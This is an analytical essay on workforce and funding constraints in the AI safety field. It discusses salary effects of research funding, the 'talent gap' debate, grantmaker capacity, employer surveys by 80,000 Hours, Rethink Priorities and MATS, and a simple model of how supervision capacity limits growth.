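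Pay also affects how much research a funder gets for its money. Most research and development spending goes on salaries, and the number of trained scientists changes slowly. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used American wage data to show that government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who did defence-related work. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get these rises, according to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, an article about the study. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how effective research policy is might be 30 to 50 percent too high, because some of the money pays the same people more for the same work. Private companies that got no government money also had to pay their scientists more.

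Suppose an AI safety funder pays 50 researchers $200,000 each and adds 10 percent to this $10 million payroll. If salaries stay the same, it can employ five more people. If competition for staff raises everyone's pay by 5 percent, it can employ only 2.4 more ($11 million / $210,000 ≈ 52.4), and over half of the new money goes to higher salaries.

How far this applies to AI safety probably depends on whom the funder hires. Safety nonprofits employ a tiny fraction of the world's software engineers and can hire more without affecting salaries. Experienced safety research leads are a much smaller group, and several funders bidding for them at once could raise their pay considerably without increasing their number. A later study of industries in richer countries and of French firms, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, is also evidence against Goolsbee's pessimism about private research.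 It found that 10 percent more government-financed research led to 4.3 percent more privately funded research. Wage and employment data suggested that the private increase reflected more research jobs as well as higher labour costs.

The supply of workers responds to pay if training is short enough. In the early 2000s, American oil companies raised starting salaries for petroleum engineers after decades of little hiring. Graduate numbers began rising within two or three years and by 2015 were five times those of 2005–2006, according to Freeman and Salzman (2018), in *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"*. By then the oil price had fallen and there were more graduates than the industry was hiring. Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003), in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*, warn that it is destabilizing to train more scientists without also creating jobs at least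 ten years ahead. The warning seems relevant to AI safety, where fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice McAleese's count of the whole workforce.

### From "talent gaps" to vetting

The argument about money and people in this field goes back to *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, which Benjamin Todd wrote for 80,000 Hours in 2015. At the time, many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, planned to earn a lot and donate it. Todd argued that the movement already had access to large amounts of money and that its causes needed people more. AI safety was one of his examples, since donors were ready to give more than the available researchers could use. Over the next three years, 80,000 Hours also wrote that the world desperately needed AI strategists and that operations management was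 the movement's biggest bottleneck.

By November 2018 Todd thought the phrase was causing confusion. He wrote that fields are rarely short of talent in general, but lack particular kinds of people. AI safety, for example, needed machine learning researchers able to do field-defining work, and people who understood the issues and could run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff. The more specific the requirement, the fewer people can meet it, so a severe shortage might mean that most talented people could not easily contribute. Todd added that if a typical employer accepts 1 to 10 percent of applicants, one three times as keen to hire still rejects at least 70 percent.

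His explanation for the shortage closely resembles Arrow and Capron's. From 2014, large new funders entered these fields, especially Coefficient Giving. Demand for people to fill certain key positions jumped, and the supply could not rise as quickly.

Not everyone saw the clarification. In early 2019 an anonymous job-seeker described on the Effective Altruism Forum how hard it had been to get work at the movement's organizations. The writer had heard about talent gaps and expected a generally capable person to find a job fairly easily. Others with similar experiences replied, and some readers accused 80,000 Hours of misleading people. That April the charity warned, in a note added to the 2015 article, that the article might mislead anyone who did not also read the clarification.

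Another explanation, which gained support on the forum in 2019, is that the field had money and applicants but too few people who could judge which applicants and projects were good. Funders and employers short of this vetting capacity would back people they already knew and turn down the rest, many of them wrongly. This accounts for unspent money and unemployed talent at the same time, which a simple shortage of either funds or people cannot. It is difficult to test because nobody follows the rejected candidates to see how well they would have done.

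The balance between funding and people kept changing. In August 2021, 80,000 Hours added a second note to the old article, linking to an update on how both had changed over five years. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with a philanthropic fund that had quickly become an important source of money for AI safety. Organizations that had been counting on the fund's grants had to look elsewhere, and money suddenly became their main shortage.

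Two organizations that train people for the field made a prominent claim in April 2026 that generalists are the main shortage, while announcing a residency for them. They counted about seven fellowships for non-research work, with around 300 places that year. They also reported that a non-research vacancy often attracts hundreds of applicants, but only zero to five have the necessary commitment, knowledge of the field and general competence. Both organizations had a programme to promote, though they also drew on conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

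The organizations' evidence shows that generalists are hard to find, but it doesn't establish that they are the binding constraint, because an employer may search for a year for someone who would add little. The organizations explicitly did not claim that generalists have more impact than researchers. To identify the binding constraint, they would have to compare how much another generalist and another researcher would add, and at what cost.

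### Too few people to give the money away

A foundation with too few grantmakers can leave good projects unfunded even when it has money to spend. Julian Hazell, who used to make grants at Coefficient Giving and now works at the Astralis Foundation, estimates that the world has 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers. The listed funders gave roughly $540 million in 2025, or $9 million to $18 million per grantmaker. Coefficient estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, well above that average. Coefficient may make larger grants than other funders, but its estimate comes from a recruiting post and is probably optimistic.

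Grantmaking teams are growing quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled in the same time. But Jake Mendel of Coefficient has written that when the foundation isn't doing something people would like it to do, there is a good chance that it lacks the capacity to think about it. Grantmaking teams are turning down work and often hire people with little professional experience, which by the economist's tests is some of the clearest evidence of a shortage in the field.

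Forecast increases in funding from Longview and the OpenAI Foundation total $540 million for 2026. At $30 million per grantmaker, that would require 18 more grantmakers, a large addition to the present 30 to 60. Anthropic's staff could add to this funding if the company's shares began trading publicly, since employees could then sell their shares more easily and donate the proceeds. In spring 2026, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of a listing by the end of March 2027 at 84 percent. The odds of a listing are little help in predicting how much employees would give to AI safety or how soon.

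People disagree about whether foundations should fill the gap with junior staff. 80,000 Hours has described grantmaking as a job people usually move into after excelling in a particular field. But Coefficient was Hazell's first full-time AI safety job after graduate school, and Mendel says even junior grantmakers can help develop the foundation's technical strategy. Critics worry most about policy grants, because some of the people who assess advocacy groups have hardly any advocacy experience.

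A governance grantmaker who also started young gives three reasons for hiring young grantmakers. An experienced person who moves into grantmaking leaves another job in which senior people are scarce. Foundations also need judgement, initiative and commitment to the cause, which they have found experienced outsiders do not always have. Finally, advocacy experience teaches less than people suppose, because it takes years to find out whether a campaign worked, and often nobody ever finds out.

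The first point is a good one, and the foundation can weigh it for each candidate. The last is also a reason against hiring juniors to make policy grants. If advocates rarely learn which of their efforts succeeded, a young grantmaker will find it just as hard to learn which policy grants did, so a foundation can't rely on several years in the job to make up for a lack of experience. Grantmakers can often judge technical grants sooner, for example by whether a team produced the test or tool it promised, so the case for hiring juniors is stronger there.

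### Organizations that are short of money

None of this helps a small organization that has found the right person but cannot pay a salary. Coefficient Giving does not fund some categories of project because of its own positioning, so work in those categories may be short of money however much Coefficient has to spend. Adding grantmakers there would not change this, but a new funder with different limits would.

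Small organizations may also accept free work that they could not afford to buy. Marais, the web designer, did volunteer projects for organizations that may have had a use for her skills but no budget for them, or may have valued the work at less than it would have cost.

Rejected applicants often can't tell whether the funder lacked money, lacked time to assess the proposal properly or disliked the idea. Funders could make this much clearer by publishing how many proposals they wanted to support but could not afford, and how many they never had time to assess. Many unaffordable proposals would be evidence that the field needs more money, while many unassessed ones would be evidence for hiring more grantmakers. 80,000 Hours has long said that donations remain valuable even where skills are scarcer than money. A nonprofit that has found a good candidate but has no money may be unable to hire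 them without a donation.

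## Asking employers what they need

Employers know their own unfilled posts better than anyone else, so several groups have tried to identify the field's shortages by asking them. 80,000 Hours and others have surveyed leaders in effective altruism since 2016, and MATS interviewed AI safety employers in 2024 and 2025. The leader surveys became known for the very large sums that employers said their recent hires were worth. Many readers took these sums as a sign that the movement badly needed applicants.

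### The leader surveys

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) surveyed 38 people, most of them at a leaders' forum in Oakland. Only six of those approached did not take part. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated how constrained their organizations were by talent at 2.5 and by funding at 1.2. But they estimated, on average, that they could do 36 percent more good with twice the funding and 48 percent more with twice the pool of applicants, a much smaller gap.

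A year later, 37 people answered the survey in 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). They could pick up to six skills that their own organization would need over the next five years, and six that the whole movement would need. Machine learning and AI expertise got 11 votes for respondents' own organizations and 19 for the movement, while government and policy experts got 7 and 23. A leader who thinks the movement is short of policy experts may not plan to hire one, and 80,000 Hours could not tell whether respondents wanted these people in government, in existing policy organizations or in new ones.

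In the 2019 survey, respondents most often said the movement needed policy expertise and management, which each got around 12 or 13 percent of all responses. Machine learning and AI expertise got about 7 percent. None of these surveys was specifically about AI safety. In 2018, five of the 37 respondents came from OpenAI, DeepMind and three smaller groups that worked mainly on AI. Most of the others worked on effective altruism itself, on several risks, or on poverty and animal welfare.

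### What a recent hire is worth

The 2018 survey asked leaders how much money they would need today to make up for a typical recent hire having to stop working, for them or anyone else, for the next three years. The median answer was $450,000 for a junior hire and $3 million for a senior one, up from $250,000 and $1 million in 2017. Nine of the 27 people who answered for a senior hire wanted at least $10 million. Senior hires could include a founder or chief executive, which explains some of the highest answers.

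The question is about people who have already been selected and trained, and whom the employer has seen at work, so $450,000 is not an estimate of what an applicant for the next junior post is worth to the employer.

Suppose an organization hires five junior researchers who look equally promising on their first day. After a year, one is excellent, and losing her for three years would be as bad as losing $1.5 million. Two are good, and losing either for three years would be as bad as losing $400,000. The other two did not work out and have left. The director thinks of the three who remain and values a typical recent hire at their average, about $770,000.

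The next applicant could turn out like any of the five, so her expected value is $460,000 ($2.3 million / 5). If finding and training her takes $150,000 worth of senior staff time, that leaves $310,000. The organization could instead hire the runner-up, whose expected value after the same costs is $250,000. The applicant therefore adds $60,000 by taking the job, less than a tenth of the figure the director would give in a survey.

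The numbers are invented, but the forum article *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* gives the same explanation for why employers who value their staff highly hire few people. The surveyed organizations had made about 30 to 50 hires in the previous year, or roughly two each. In the comments, the person who wrote the survey question explained that it asked about past hires because leaders could judge their value more reliably than that of future hires. The same person called this framing "probably a mistake", because the values of past and future hires differ much more than most readers realized.

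The answers also depend on what a leader could do with the money. An organization that already raises all it can use may do only a tenth as much good with another dollar as a poorer charity. In that case, if it asks for $1 million to give up a hire, the poorer charity could make up for the loss with $100,000. Respondents could have imagined giving the money away, but 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) says many probably did not. It also says most respondents probably spent only a couple of minutes on their answers, and advises against relying on the exact figures for career decisions.

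An example in the same article helps explain why employers reject people who could do the job. Three applicants would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 worth of a manager's time. Once that time is subtracted, the first adds $50,000, the second $10,000 and the third nothing. The first applicant produces only 36 percent more than the second but is worth five times as much to the employer.

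### Better questions, lower values

80,000 Hours drafted a replacement question in which a genie offers the employer either an applicant or a sum of money for any organizations the employer chooses. The applicant is better than the next best by as much as the employer's last hire seemed to be at the time. This removes both problems, because the employer doesn't know how the applicant would turn out and can send the money wherever it would do the most good.

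The questions in Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* are simpler. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 25 people at a meeting of those who run effective altruism's main community-building organizations. It asked how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and how much for leaving the post empty. It also asked how much money the whole movement would need in place of a new member with the same potential as a typical hire. These are the average answers, with those from the earlier surveys:

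| What respondents put a value on | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a recent hire for three years (2017) | $1.2 million | $7.6 million |
| Keeping a recent hire for three years (2018) | $1.05 million | $7.4 million |
| Hiring the first choice, not the second (2024) | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| Hiring the first choice, not leaving the post empty (2024) | $272,000 | $1.45 million |
| A person with a typical hire's potential joining the movement (2024) | $2.0 million | $7.3 million |

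For a senior post, employers valued getting their first choice rather than their second at about a sixteenth of the 2018 figure for a recent hire. Both the question and the respondents had changed, so the drop does not mean that staff became less valuable. A few people also gave very large sums, which pulled the averages far above the typical answer. Several respondents said the questions were too difficult.

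The first 2024 row matters most to someone with a job offer, because the employer can usually turn to another candidate. Recruitment projects don't create posts, and the junior person in the last row still has to find one in which to use their potential. This weakens the row's apparent case for spending much more on recruitment, though Rethink Priorities notes that a project that brings in one such person a year would seem to justify a $2 million budget.

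The median respondent valued a second-choice junior hire at $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might barely cover the cost of employing them. If so, many employers would do better to leave a post empty than to hire the runner-up. But this assumes that respondents did not subtract the salary before answering. A careful respondent would have done so, because an empty post saves the salary, and the $95,000 would then be a gain beyond the salary.

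### What AI safety employers told MATS

MATS's interviews are closer to the subject. In the winter and spring of 2024, it spoke for between half an hour and two hours with each of 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders. It sorted their needs by type of employer, using its division of researchers into iterators, who run experiments quickly, connectors, who create research agendas, and amplifiers, who manage and coordinate:

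| Type of employer | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 FTE | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 FTE | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research (funders' view) | Iterators | Connectors |

Labs had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to work through it. Small organizations usually had founders who could handle the management, and little money to hire managers. Their need for amplifiers became strong as they approached 20 staff. University researchers also wanted iterators most, though they valued connectors more than the labs or small organizations did.

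Demand for connectors was low partly because many small organizations were founded by a connector and exist to pursue that founder's ideas. A reader of the 2024 findings compared asking existing organizations about connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Connectors may be most useful as founders, and interviews with employers can't cover organizations that don't exist yet. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about founders.

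Another reader, who worked on interpretability at Anthropic, doubted that labs everywhere needed iterators most and said managers were the most important hires for that team. MATS saw no contradiction, since an employer needs fewer managers than researchers. A typical interviewee might ask for 50 iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. Such an employer might still gain most from hiring a manager next. The ranking is therefore more useful for deciding how many people of each type to train than for finding which shortage most limits employers.

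When MATS Research interviewed 23 people at the end of 2025, technical organizations complained mainly that they had too few senior staff to supervise newcomers. Some larger organizations did have the capacity to take more people, but internal headcount rules prevented them.

Interviewees trusted references from colleagues they knew more than they trusted publications, but they found general academic references of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some employers instead wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of a fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. That could help fellows whose mentor is well known, but it wouldn't help a good applicant who never got a mentor.

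Employers still wanted iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine experiments. The report's author told a reader that labs were already looking for a mixture of the two types, or at least for iterators with exceptional research taste.

Connectors take years to develop, so training programmes that wait for the predicted vacancies to appear will produce them too late. But in 2024 MATS thought the field was probably attracting too many inexperienced connectors for the jobs available. If employers are wrong about the next two years, programmes that act on their prediction will make this worse. Encouraging iterators to choose more of their own research questions is safer, because employers already want iterators who do this.

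### Reasons for caution

All of these samples are small, and the organizers chose whom to ask. A commenter on *Survey of leaders in the EA community*, a forum discussion of the 2017 results, objected that the survey should not be treated as a general survey of the movement's leaders because many respondents worked on the far future. This matters less for AI safety, because organizations concerned with the far future were more likely to work on it. The 2024 forum is a weaker source on AI safety, since its organizers invited people with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions.

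The organizers of the 2023 forum asked 54 AI safety experts what kinds of talent the field most lacked, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Nineteen (35 percent) replied, and those with strong opinions about hiring may have been more likely to answer.

The answers are also less independent than they look. Some leaders had read the 2017 results before they took the 2018 survey, so their similarly high values aren't surprising. In a separate survey, 41 people invited to the 2023 forum rated how far their organization's priorities deferred to Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). If several employers want the same kind of person, they may have reached that view separately, or they may expect their main funder to pay for such hires.

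MATS published its interview findings as anonymous summaries. Anonymity probably made people more candid, but readers can't tell whether a need came from a lab with dozens of posts or a group of five. MATS Research describes the 2025 work as a synthesis of impressions, and one person conducted all the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. The report doesn't give the number of technical organizations interviewed, so readers can't tell how many made up the "majority" that expected to need connectors. The governance findings come from fewer interviews than the technical ones.

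MATS also has an interest in the results, because it trains researchers and relies on donations. The 2025 report describes fellowships as crucial for hiring, thanks three funders and invites further donations. This is a reason to look for other evidence of how useful fellowships are, but not to dismiss the whole report. MATS also reported two findings that a training programme would have little reason to invent. Employers found three-month projects too short to judge whether someone could work independently, and they could not absorb many of the promising juniors entering the field.

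A reader of the 2025 report asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 findings held up, and worried that the expected jobs for connectors and amplifiers might never appear. The author replied that MATS had not expressly assessed this. He thought the three types were still useful but the emphasis was shifting, and that the earlier predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change". He suggested looking again in two years. Employers said in both years that they wanted iterators, so their wishes were fairly stable, but this does not show whether they hired the people they asked for.

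An employer's own hiring round can give a very different impression from a survey. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a post from Apollo, then a new organization, estimated that many more applicants met a reasonable standard than Apollo could hire, and said that those applicants alone could have started "a handful of new orgs". The estimate may be too high, since the round was still open and the post argued for founding more organizations. But an employer in this position could truthfully tell an interviewer that it needed more researchers while rejecting many who could do the work.

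### Checking what employers say

A planner can test a stated need by turning it into a countable prediction and checking it against what employers do over the next year. For instance, "Growing organizations want amplifiers" could become a prediction about how many research-management and project-management posts a fixed list of technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff will advertise and fill in the next 12 months. The planner should also track, at the same organizations, a job that nobody called scarce. Otherwise, general growth in the field would look like confirmation of the stated need.

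Each month, the planner records which posts have appeared on the employers' websites and which have gone. An advertisement may disappear because the employer gave up on filling the post, so the planner asks what happened, and whether anyone was hired without an advertisement. The planner compares pay with that of the same post a year earlier and with what suitable candidates could earn elsewhere. At the end of the year, staff pages and a short email to each employer should show how many people started and how many are still there.

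| What happens during the year | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The employer opens no posts | It lacks the money, approval or supervisors to act on the need |
| Posts stay open and pay barely changes | It cannot or will not pay enough, or is rejecting people who could do the job |
| Posts stay open although pay rises | Suitable people are scarce |
| Posts fill quickly and people stay | It needed staff, but had no trouble finding them |

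If jobs stay unfilled while pay barely changes, the planner can ask employers how many rejected applicants they would have hired with one more supervisor, and how many finalists turned the job down over pay. In 2017, one leader guessed that raising salaries by 50 percent would increase hiring by only about 10 percent, while another wanted to raise salaries because good candidates probably didn't know about the jobs. A record of rejected offers would help show whether each leader was right about their own organization.

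Employers interviewed in 2025 preferred people who need little supervision. Vacancies support this finding, since only about 6 percent of the posts AIS Hiring Snapshot counted in June 2026 were open to people early in their careers. The prediction about connectors will take longer to test. Employers expected it to come true in about two years, so if they are right, by the end of 2027 there should be noticeably more posts for people who set their own research agenda, and more people working in them.

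## Working out how fast newcomers can be absorbed

An organization with money and applicants can still be unable to grow if it has too few supervisors, as many that MATS Research interviewed do. Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) explains why this can hold back almost any organization. Penrose argued that the growth rate of every firm is limited mainly by the capacity of its managers (Michie and Oughton, 2024, *Edith Penrose's influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy*). Economists at the time rarely asked what went on inside a company. *Edith Penrose* (Langlois, 2024) traces her understanding of firms to the summer of 1954, which she spent inside the Hercules Powder Company, a large American chemicals maker.

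She starts by observing that managers work as a team. They have to know about the firm's plans and approve them, and they rely on experience of working together that nobody can fully write down. A new manager, however able, gains this experience by working alongside the existing ones, who still have their ordinary jobs to do. The firm can hire as many people as it can pay for, but they become useful managers only as fast as the existing managers can train them.

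The need for managers to train newcomers limits how fast a firm can grow, but not its final size. Suppose a firm has ten managers, and each can train one newcomer a year without neglecting other work. It can have 20 managers after one year, 40 after two and 80 after three. If it tries to reach 40 in the first year, each manager has to train three people at once. Some of the newcomers will learn too little to train anyone, so growth slows in the second year. Economists call this slowdown after rapid growth the Penrose effect.

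The evidence for it is mixed. *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* (Tan and Mahoney, 2007) describes earlier tests as "supportive, but not robust", with an effect that varies by type of firm and expansion. *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory* (Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson, 2007) followed 6,433 Swedish firms that grew between 1987 and 1996, and separated jobs that a firm created itself from jobs it acquired by buying other firms. In years when a firm created jobs itself, it created them more slowly if it had grown quickly this way in any of the previous three years.

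Training costs may not be the main reason. The economist Paul Geroski argued that the costs of expanding a business do not appear to be very high, since they have little visible effect on companies' growth rates. Lockett and colleagues thought that growing firms also use up their easiest opportunities. This second explanation probably matters less in AI safety, which has many unsolved problems, but it makes the Swedish results weak evidence that supervision in particular limits growth. Employers in the field describe the same problem as Penrose without being asked about her theory, which is a better reason to take it seriously here.

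### A model of supervision

In a simple model of this limit, each senior researcher supervises *k* juniors, and each year a share *p* of the juniors become senior and a share *a* of the seniors leave. For every senior, there are therefore *kp* new seniors and *a* departures a year, so the senior group's annual growth rate is at most *kp* − *a*.

With *k* = 3, *p* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.10, the field can grow by at most 20 percent a year (3 × 0.10 − 0.10). If it starts with 100 seniors and 300 juniors, 30 juniors become senior and 10 seniors leave during the year. That leaves 120 seniors, who can supervise 360 juniors. Since 270 of the original juniors remain, the field can take in 90 newcomers that year, even if more apply.

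A funder in a hurry might ask each senior to supervise six juniors. If the juniors then get so little attention that only 4 percent become senior each year, the maximum falls to 14 percent (6 × 0.04 − 0.10). All the inputs in this table are illustrative:

| | Three juniors per senior | Six juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors who become senior each year (*p*) | 10% | 4% |
| Seniors who leave each year (*a*) | 10% | 10% |
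| Growth per year (*kp* − *a*) | 20% | 14% |
| Seniors at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Seniors after five years | 249 | 193 |
| Seniors after ten years | 619 | 371 |
| All staff at the start | 400 | 700 |
| All staff after five years | 995 | 1,348 |
| All staff after ten years | 2,477 | 2,595 |

The overloaded field has fewer seniors from the first year onwards, but more staff in total for almost 11 years. A funder who judged progress by headcount would therefore think for a decade that overloading was working. Its actual value depends on how much the extra juniors produce. If stretched supervision halves each junior's output, 600 juniors do no more work than 300 did, and the field has lost future seniors without gaining anything. If output barely falls, overloading could be a reasonable choice for someone who expects the most important work to come in the next three years.

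Doubling the number of juniors speeds up the growth of the senior group only if *p* falls by less than half, so in this example *p* must stay above 5 percent. Keeping seniors also helps. If five of the ten seniors who would have left decide to stay, growth rises from 20 to 25 percent, the same as if 35 juniors had become senior instead of 30.

### Evidence for the three numbers

The best evidence is for *k*, though it covers several kinds of supervision. One of the people behind MATS's 2024 interviews estimated, in reply to a reader, that a new safety team needs one or two amplifiers to manage every five to ten iterators, and that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. Groups are smaller in fellowships. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, by a researcher who managed six groups on one programme, describes one mentor for three or four fellows as typical.

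These figures suggest that three juniors per senior is a reasonable value for close research supervision and that six is possible for a manager who does little else. They don't show how much attention the juniors got or how they turned out. MATS Research doesn't say how many juniors a senior can mentor before quality drops.

There is hardly any evidence on the value of *p*. Fellowships report how many of their graduates work in the field, but not how many now supervise others. A planner could get a first estimate by listing the people who were junior researchers at 20 organizations three years ago and counting how many now lead a project or team. Comparing juniors who shared a supervisor with two others to juniors who shared one with five would also give some idea of how quickly *p* falls as *k* rises. The samples would be small, and the comparison could be biased because the best supervisors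 may attract both more juniors and better ones.

Nobody seems to have measured *a* either, and the same list would help to estimate it. In this model, someone who becomes a grantmaker or returns to full-time research counts as a departure, because the juniors lose a supervisor. The rate could therefore be well above the share of people who leave AI safety altogether.

*p* and *a* are guesses, so the 20 percent is not a forecast. It happens to fall within the 16 to 26 percent range for recent growth in technical staff, but other plausible values of *p* and *a* would give 5 percent or 40 percent.

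### Research managers and group supervision

Research managers can take over planning, progress checks and team problems, which leaves mentors more time for research questions. If this lets each mentor take on a fourth fellow with no loss of quality, *k* rises from three to four, and the illustrative growth rate rises from 20 to 30 percent.

Ryan Kidd of MATS told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that amplifiers such as research managers were the field's "low hanging fruit". MATS hires research managers and trains the researchers they support, so Kidd has an interest in the claim, but the costs look reasonable. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), a job advertisement, offers $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley to people with two to five years of relevant experience. Fellows' estimates imply that a manager adds about as much as one extra fellow, whose stipend and computing would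 cost $169,000 over a full year at the programme's weekly rates. A manager therefore costs about as much as an extra fellow but doesn't need another place with a mentor. If a programme's mentors still have free places, admitting another fellow would be about as good.

How many people a manager can support depends on the job. A manager at MATS supports about six. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* describes one manager for five groups, or 15 to 20 fellows, and *Research Manager, AI Governance*, a listing for a part-time post, mentions eight to 14. A manager with 20 fellows can keep projects on schedule but will rarely have time to read the fellows' work closely.

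Good candidates for research manager are often researchers, so hiring them takes time away from research. The researcher who managed six groups argues that three months in the job teaches how different teams succeed and fail, which would take over a year to learn by joining five projects in turn. But new managers make no progress on their own research in that time, may lose momentum on existing projects and can find managing others emotionally taxing. Two signs that research managers aren't helping are that mentors spend as many hours on each fellow as before, and that projects finish on time but answer questions no senior researcher thinks worth asking.

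Group supervision can let a program take on more fellows without hiring another mentor. A mentor with six hours a week can give three fellows on separate projects two hours each. The same mentor could instead supervise six fellows in two teams of three, meeting each full team for three hours a week. This doubles the number of fellows and gives each one an extra hour with the mentor, though all of that time is shared with teammates.

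The drawback is that six people now work on two questions, so most of them get little practice in choosing one. That could lower *p*, since people need this practice to become research leads. If nobody in a team can propose the next project, the team is producing few future supervisors, even if it carries out its current plan well.

### Managers from outside

An organization can also hire people who have managed researchers or engineers elsewhere. In the model, five such hires a year in a field with 100 seniors would add five percentage points to growth. A management post is easier to fill if the manager does not also have to set the research direction. Google DeepMind has separated the two jobs by having both people managers and research leads.

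Managers hired from outside make the shortage slightly worse at first, because the existing senior staff have to explain the work to them. Penrose expected new managers to take time to become fully productive. Organizations should therefore hire managers before the need is urgent, which is hard for a nonprofit on yearly grants. If staff still take every difficult decision to the founder six months after a manager joins, the organization is paying another salary without having gained any capacity.

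Tan and Mahoney studied Japanese manufacturers that entered American industries between 1978 and 1990. Their results support the view that firms that sent more of their own staff at the start were better able to keep growing. The staff from Japan could train local employees in how the firm worked. A safety organization opening an office in another city could likewise send several experienced people instead of one to train new hires, though the original office would have fewer supervisors for a while.

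An organization could also take on a whole team. Lockett and colleagues found that Swedish firms that had recently bought other firms went on to create more jobs of their own. This may be partly because an acquired firm comes with managers who already know their staff, although Lockett and colleagues put more weight on the new knowledge it brings. Nonprofits can't buy each other in the same way, but one could hire an entire research group when its employer closes.

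### Founding new organizations

At a new organization, people who might otherwise have waited years for promotion can start supervising sooner. MATS reports that about 10 percent of its pre-2025 participants have founded AI safety organizations. Tan and Mahoney cite two studies of American firms, which found that firms expanding through franchises grew faster than those opening their own outlets, which need more from the firm's own managers. A funder that supports ten independent groups likewise relies on ten sets of founders to manage them.

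Starting a new organization adds supervisors to the field only if the founders would not have supervised anyone otherwise. When a research lead with six juniors leaves a lab to start a nonprofit, the lab loses a supervisor. The field gains more when the founder is an experienced manager from another industry or a researcher whose employer had no room for another team.

Founders also find it harder than researchers do to show funders that they are worth funding. Kidd told Haimes that a researcher can publish an excellent paper and get a reference from a well-known supervisor, but that a founder has no such standard path. He recommends more incubators, which help people start organizations, and he advises one called Catalyze Impact. Many large funders start by giving three to six months of funding to produce a first version of the work. This is cheap for the funder, but a founder with a six-month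 grant may have to start looking for the next one almost immediately.

Each new group needs its own accounts, payroll, office and board, and small groups may duplicate each other's research. Five of the experienced professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had started building something independently after months of trying to enter the field, and three were considering it. One interviewee worried that this would produce many disconnected efforts when promising existing projects needed help to grow. The same person thought trying many things at once might still be the best strategy, since nobody knows which approach will work.

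After a year, a funder can check how many people the founder supervises and whether anyone else in the group could supervise them. If the founder still spends most of the week on fundraising and administration, the group has probably reduced the field's capacity to supervise.

### Work that needs less supervision

The last option is to give people work they can do largely alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has research affiliates who do conceptual research without a line manager. According to CLR's *Open Position*, a research manager is their main source of regular support. This makes better use of independent researchers who can already judge their own ideas, but it does little to train beginners.

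Organizations can also divide some work into small tasks with a clear test of success, such as building a website or cleaning a dataset, and pay freelancers to do them. *AI safety should hire more freelancers for generalist work* and the discussion around it also describe drawbacks. A short project doesn't justify vetting a freelancer as carefully as an employee, but someone has to notice poor work and reassign it. Freelancers may also see deeper problems in an organization but keep quiet for fear of overstepping. The arrangement fails if senior staff spend longer writing instructions and correcting the results than they would have spent supervising an employee.

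### Limits that organizations choose

Some people in the field think that employers create much of the shortage themselves. Seven of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* described hiring as very cautious. Interviewees also described organizations that openly preferred leaving a position empty to risking a wrong hire, and contrasted this caution with the field's willingness to take risks with grants. A reader who had worked in regulated finance commented that employers there accept occasional bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving a position open.

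Unwillingness to hire outsiders may have a similar effect. A public health worker with over 20 years' experience wrote that several people had called former government employees "too rigid and rule-bound" for AI safety, though her own work had mostly involved new problems with too little information and money. Another professional, with about 15 years in digital products, found that organizations couldn't say how they would use those skills. People still looking for work are likely to notice unfair rejections more than fair ones, but some of the examples concern experienced managers, who could relieve the shortage.

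The case for cautious hiring is stronger when supervisors are scarce, because a bad hire takes up a place that a better one could have had, but leaving a place empty also wastes it. Suppose an employer can fill a post at once with someone who has a 60 percent chance of doing well, and finds out after six months whether they are. If it replaces anyone who does badly with a similar candidate, it gets an average of about 20 months of good work over two years. An employer that searches for eight months before each hire, for candidates with a 90 percent chance, gets about 15.

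These numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out the harm a bad hire can do. Someone who leaks confidential research or drives away a good colleague may do far more damage than the loss of five months of work. A nonprofit may also be reluctant to dismiss someone after six months and end up keeping them for two years. Long searches make more sense for jobs with access to secrets or authority over others than for junior research jobs on fixed-term contracts.

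The standard for managers is partly a choice too. The MATS interviewer who estimated how many managers a team needs also predicted that Anthropic would make its management jobs somewhat less demanding if a shortage of managers seriously held back its growth. Headcount rules are more clearly a choice, and they stop some larger organizations from growing even when they have the capacity.

A funder can find out which limit applies by asking each senior researcher at an organization how many juniors they supervise now and how many more they could take on next month. If none of them could take on more, hiring a research manager or a new team lead will probably help more than another recruitment campaign. If several could take on more while good applicants are waiting, the organization should change its headcount rules or its hiring process before it asks for money to pay more supervisors.

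## Finding senior researchers and research leads

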